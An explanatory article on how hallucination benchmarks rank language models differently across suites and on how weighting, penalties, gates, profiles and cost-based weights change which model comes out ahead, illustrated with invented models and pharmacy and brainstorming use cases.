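Anthropic and OpenAI publish hallucination results in the system cards for their new models. These are the developers' own tests, so each company chooses the questions and which results to publish, and it can change that selection between models. Anthropic's September 2026 card, for example, no longer has a section on false premises, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the models have improved on that measure.

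### How ranks change within a suite

The table shows some of the largest changes in rank, based on the published scores. A lower rate is better for errors and for accepting invented names.

| Suite | Model | High rank | Low rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluLens | GPT-4o | Short questions: 1st of 13 (53% correct) | Invented names: 10th (accepted 42%) |
| HalluLens | Llama 3.1 8B | Invented names: 2nd of 13 (accepted 13%) | Short questions: 13th (9% correct) |
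| PRISM | Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning: 1st of 24 (17% errors) | Missing knowledge: 19th (13% errors) |
| FACTS | o3 | Memory: 4th of 15 (57% correct) | Grounding: 14th (36% correct) |
| FACTS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grounding: 1st of 15 (74% correct) | Search: 13th (64% correct) |

Much of the contrast between GPT-4o and Llama comes from how readily each declines to answer. Llama declined 83% of the short questions, all of which had answers, so its good result on invented names is weak evidence that it can distinguish invented names from real ones. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between results on short questions and on invented names is 0.05, calculated from the published scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both, and 0 would mean no relationship.

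Even two versions of one test can rank models differently. HalluLens has one set of invented names made by mixing parts of real species and medicine names, and another of made-up businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the names in the first set as real and 19% in the second. Bang and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.59 between the two sets' rankings of thirteen models. This means that the rankings agree on which model is ahead in 62 of the 78 possible pairs.

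Wu and colleagues report rank correlations between each pair of PRISM's four parts. The highest, 0.68, is between knowledge errors and reasoning errors, and the lowest, 0.26, is between knowledge errors and failures to follow instructions. The other four range from 0.38 to 0.48. A model's rank on one part is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on another.

The FACTS scores imply a rank correlation of 0.28 between grounding and memory and 0.04 between grounding and search. The second correlation may be low partly because Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which put that model at a disadvantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on grounding and last on search. For the memory questions, they avoided this problem by filtering with five open models that aren't in the ranking.

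### Four ways to combine results

Suppose an evaluator gives three invented models five tests of 100 items each. The first number in each cell below shows how many responses were good, and the second shows how many were harmful, such as false answers, accepted premises and unsupported claims. For the stability test, the second number shows how many questions the model changed its answer on. Any remaining responses are unhelpful but harmless, such as an "I don't know" to a question with an answer.

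| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts | 80 / 18 | 55 / 5 | 60 / 20 |
| Questions with no answer | 60 / 40 | 85 / 15 | 65 / 35 |
| False premises | 70 / 30 | 65 / 12 | 60 / 32 |
| Answers from a document | 85 / 12 | 75 / 8 | 95 / 3 |
| Stability | 85 / 15 | 90 / 10 | 80 / 20 |

The simplest total is a weighted average of the good responses:

weighted average = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

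With equal weights, as in the FACTS Score and the H-Score, model A scores 76, B 74 and C 72. This ranking depends on the weights, because doubling the weight of the questions with no answer would put B ahead by 76 to 73.

A penalty score also subtracts points for harmful responses, as the net score in AA-Omniscience does. Averaged over the five tests, A has 23 harmful responses per hundred, B has 10 and C has 22. With a penalty of *L* = 1, B scores highest at 64, compared with 53 for A and 50 for C. B scores higher than A at any penalty above about 0.15.

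A gate withholds all credit when a model fails one essential requirement. The legal test Harvey LAB-AA uses a gate. Its tasks come from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task in which a model reviews contracts for a $458 million acquisition and drafts a memo that has to meet 57 criteria. A model that misses any one of them fails the whole task. If a model met each criterion 96% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 10% of such tasks.

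According to Artificial Analysis, this all-pass rule was the only requirement when the test launched, and Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds the hallucination gate. Graders now compare each document the model writes with its sources, and a task scores zero if they find a "material" hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor errors don't trigger the gate. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations strongly influence which documents lawyers prefer.

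| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | 2nd |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% | 4th |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% | 10th |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any of the other 14 leading entries but ranked tenth. The gate probably explains much of this mismatch. The all-pass rule also contributes, because missed criteria can be spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few.

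Harvey LAB-AA applies its gate to each task. For the invented models, a simpler version gives a model no score if more than 5% of its answers from a document contain an unsupported claim. This excludes A (12%) and B (8%), so C wins with its average of 72. The winner also depends on where the limit is set. At 8%, B would qualify and win, and at 12%, A would.

The last option is a profile, which reports each measure separately and gives no total. In this profile, model A is best on facts and false premises, model B on unanswerable questions and stability, and model C on documents.

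| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 76 | 74 | 72 | A |
| Penalty score, *L* = 1 | 53 | 64 | 50 | B |
| Gate at 5% | 0 | 0 | 72 | C |
| Profile | Best on 2 tests | Best on 2 tests | Best on 1 test | None |

A profile is especially useful to a developer who is changing a model. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked maths problems and tested it again with PRISM. Its error rate on maths fell from 95% to 89%, but its knowledge errors rose from 43% to 67%, its errors on missing knowledge from 12% to 30%, and its failures to follow instructions from 35% to 62%. A developer who tested only maths would have seen a modest improvement and missed the other changes. However, a profile leaves readers to decide which measure matters for their purpose, and they may not know.

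### What a total can hide

Parts of a test suite with equal weights can have very unequal effects on the overall ranking. On FACTS, scores range from 16% to 76% on the memory questions but only from 60% to 84% on search, so the memory questions affect the ranking more. An evaluator could rescale each part to have the same spread, but this would magnify small differences on a part where the models score nearly the same.

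The measures in a suite may also use different denominators. HalluLens reports hallucination rates as shares of attempted questions. On the short questions, the rates are similar, at 48% for Llama 3.1 8B and 45% for GPT-4o, but Llama attempted only 17% of the questions while GPT-4o attempted 96%. As shares of all questions, the error rates are 8% and 43%. An average of a rate based on attempted questions and one based on all questions would be hard to interpret.

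Some totals leave out a measure that the suite reports. The FACTS Score ignores abstention, so its memory part ranks o4-mini (20% right, about 69% wrong) above GPT-5 mini (16% right, about 16% wrong). Accuracy on SimpleQA produces a similar ranking.

A test suite can count one weakness twice. One image question in FACTS shows a Mexican locomotive and asks when it was introduced. The example response identifies the train but gives the wrong year. That error looks more like a gap in memory than a failure to read the picture, and FACTS already tests memory in a separate part. A model with poor recall therefore loses points in both parts, which in effect gives recall extra weight that the designers didn't choose. A correlation between scores on two parts can suggest such an overlap but can't prove it, because a generally better model may do well on two unrelated tests.

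Weights also reflect a judgement about harm, even when they're equal. In the H-Score, a comma the instructions prohibited can lower the score as much as a false statement about medicine. Gemini 3 Pro ranks second of 24 on the H-Score because it has the best results on reasoning and instructions. It would rank 14th if the total included only the two knowledge parts.

The parts of a combined score can also have weights within them. PRISM's missing-knowledge score gives each of its 22 subtasks equal weight. Twelve of them concern invented things, which most models handle almost perfectly. These twelve contain only 20% of the questions but carry 55% of the weight. Counting every question equally would raise Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on this part from 13% to about 22% and GPT-5.2's from 6% to about 8%. The gap between the two models would nearly double with the same answers.

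Finally, suites usually test each property on different questions. If a model does well on facts about geography and badly on false premises about medicine, the cause could be the premises or the subject. A cleaner design would build every test from the same set of facts. For the opening of the Suez Canal in 1869, an evaluator could:

- ask for the year,
- ask why the canal opened in 1859,
- supply a document that doesn't give the year and ask what it says about the opening,
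- ask for the year again in other words.

A model that gave the right year but accepted the false year in the second question would have failed to use a fact it had learned, whereas a model that got both wrong might not have learned the date. Perez's test of neighbourhood descriptions comes fairly close to this design, because its ordinary questions and false premises concern the same place and facts.

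### Setting weights by the cost of an error

An evaluator who knows what a model is for can replace arbitrary weights with estimates of harm:

expected cost = sum over request types of: number of requests × (harmful rate × cost of a harmful response + unhelpful rate × cost of an unhelpful one)

The weight of each kind of error is then the number of requests of that type multiplied by how serious it is to get one wrong. The two uses below apply this weighting to models A, B and C, with invented numbers.

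In the medical example, a pharmacy uses a model to answer patients' questions about their medicines, often with the leaflet supplied. The model loses 1 point for an unhelpful reply, because the patient has to phone the pharmacist, and 20 points for a false answer. It loses 50 points for giving a dose when the patient has left out something essential, such as a child's weight.

In the brainstorming example, a museum curator asks for ideas for an exhibition and will check any that she wants to use. The score drops by half a point for a false idea, because she spends a minute ruling it out, and by 1 point for an unhelpful reply, because she may miss a good idea.

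| Request type | Pharmacy: requests per 100 | Pharmacy: cost of a harmful response | Brainstorming: requests per 100 | Brainstorming: cost of a harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts | 30 | 20 | 80 | 0.5 |
| No answer possible | 10 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| False premise | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Answer from a document | 50 | 20 | 5 | 0.5 |

Per 100 requests, the models would cost the following:

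| Use | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy assistant | 490 | 232 | 397 |
| Brainstorming | 12 | 38 | 27 |

B has the lowest penalty for the pharmacy and the highest for brainstorming. The pharmacy weights are also far from equal, since questions with no possible answer make up 10% of the requests but 22% of the total weight for harmful errors. If the pharmacy allowed the assistant to answer only from leaflets, C would have the lowest penalty, at 62, compared with 177 for B and 243 for A.

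The calculation leaves out stability because changing an answer does harm mainly when one of the answers is wrong, and the other rows already include wrong answers. Stability would need its own row where consistency matters for its own sake, such as when telling customers about refunds.

The costs can be rough estimates. B would still be the best choice for the pharmacy if every harmful response cost a tenth as much, and A would remain best for brainstorming until a false idea cost about 2.4 times as much as an unhelpful reply. The error rates are a bigger worry because the designers of SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and the FACTS memory questions all selected questions for difficulty, so error rates on these tests can't substitute for error rates in a pharmacy. To use this method for a real decision, the pharmacy would need to test the models on a sample of its own patients' questions.
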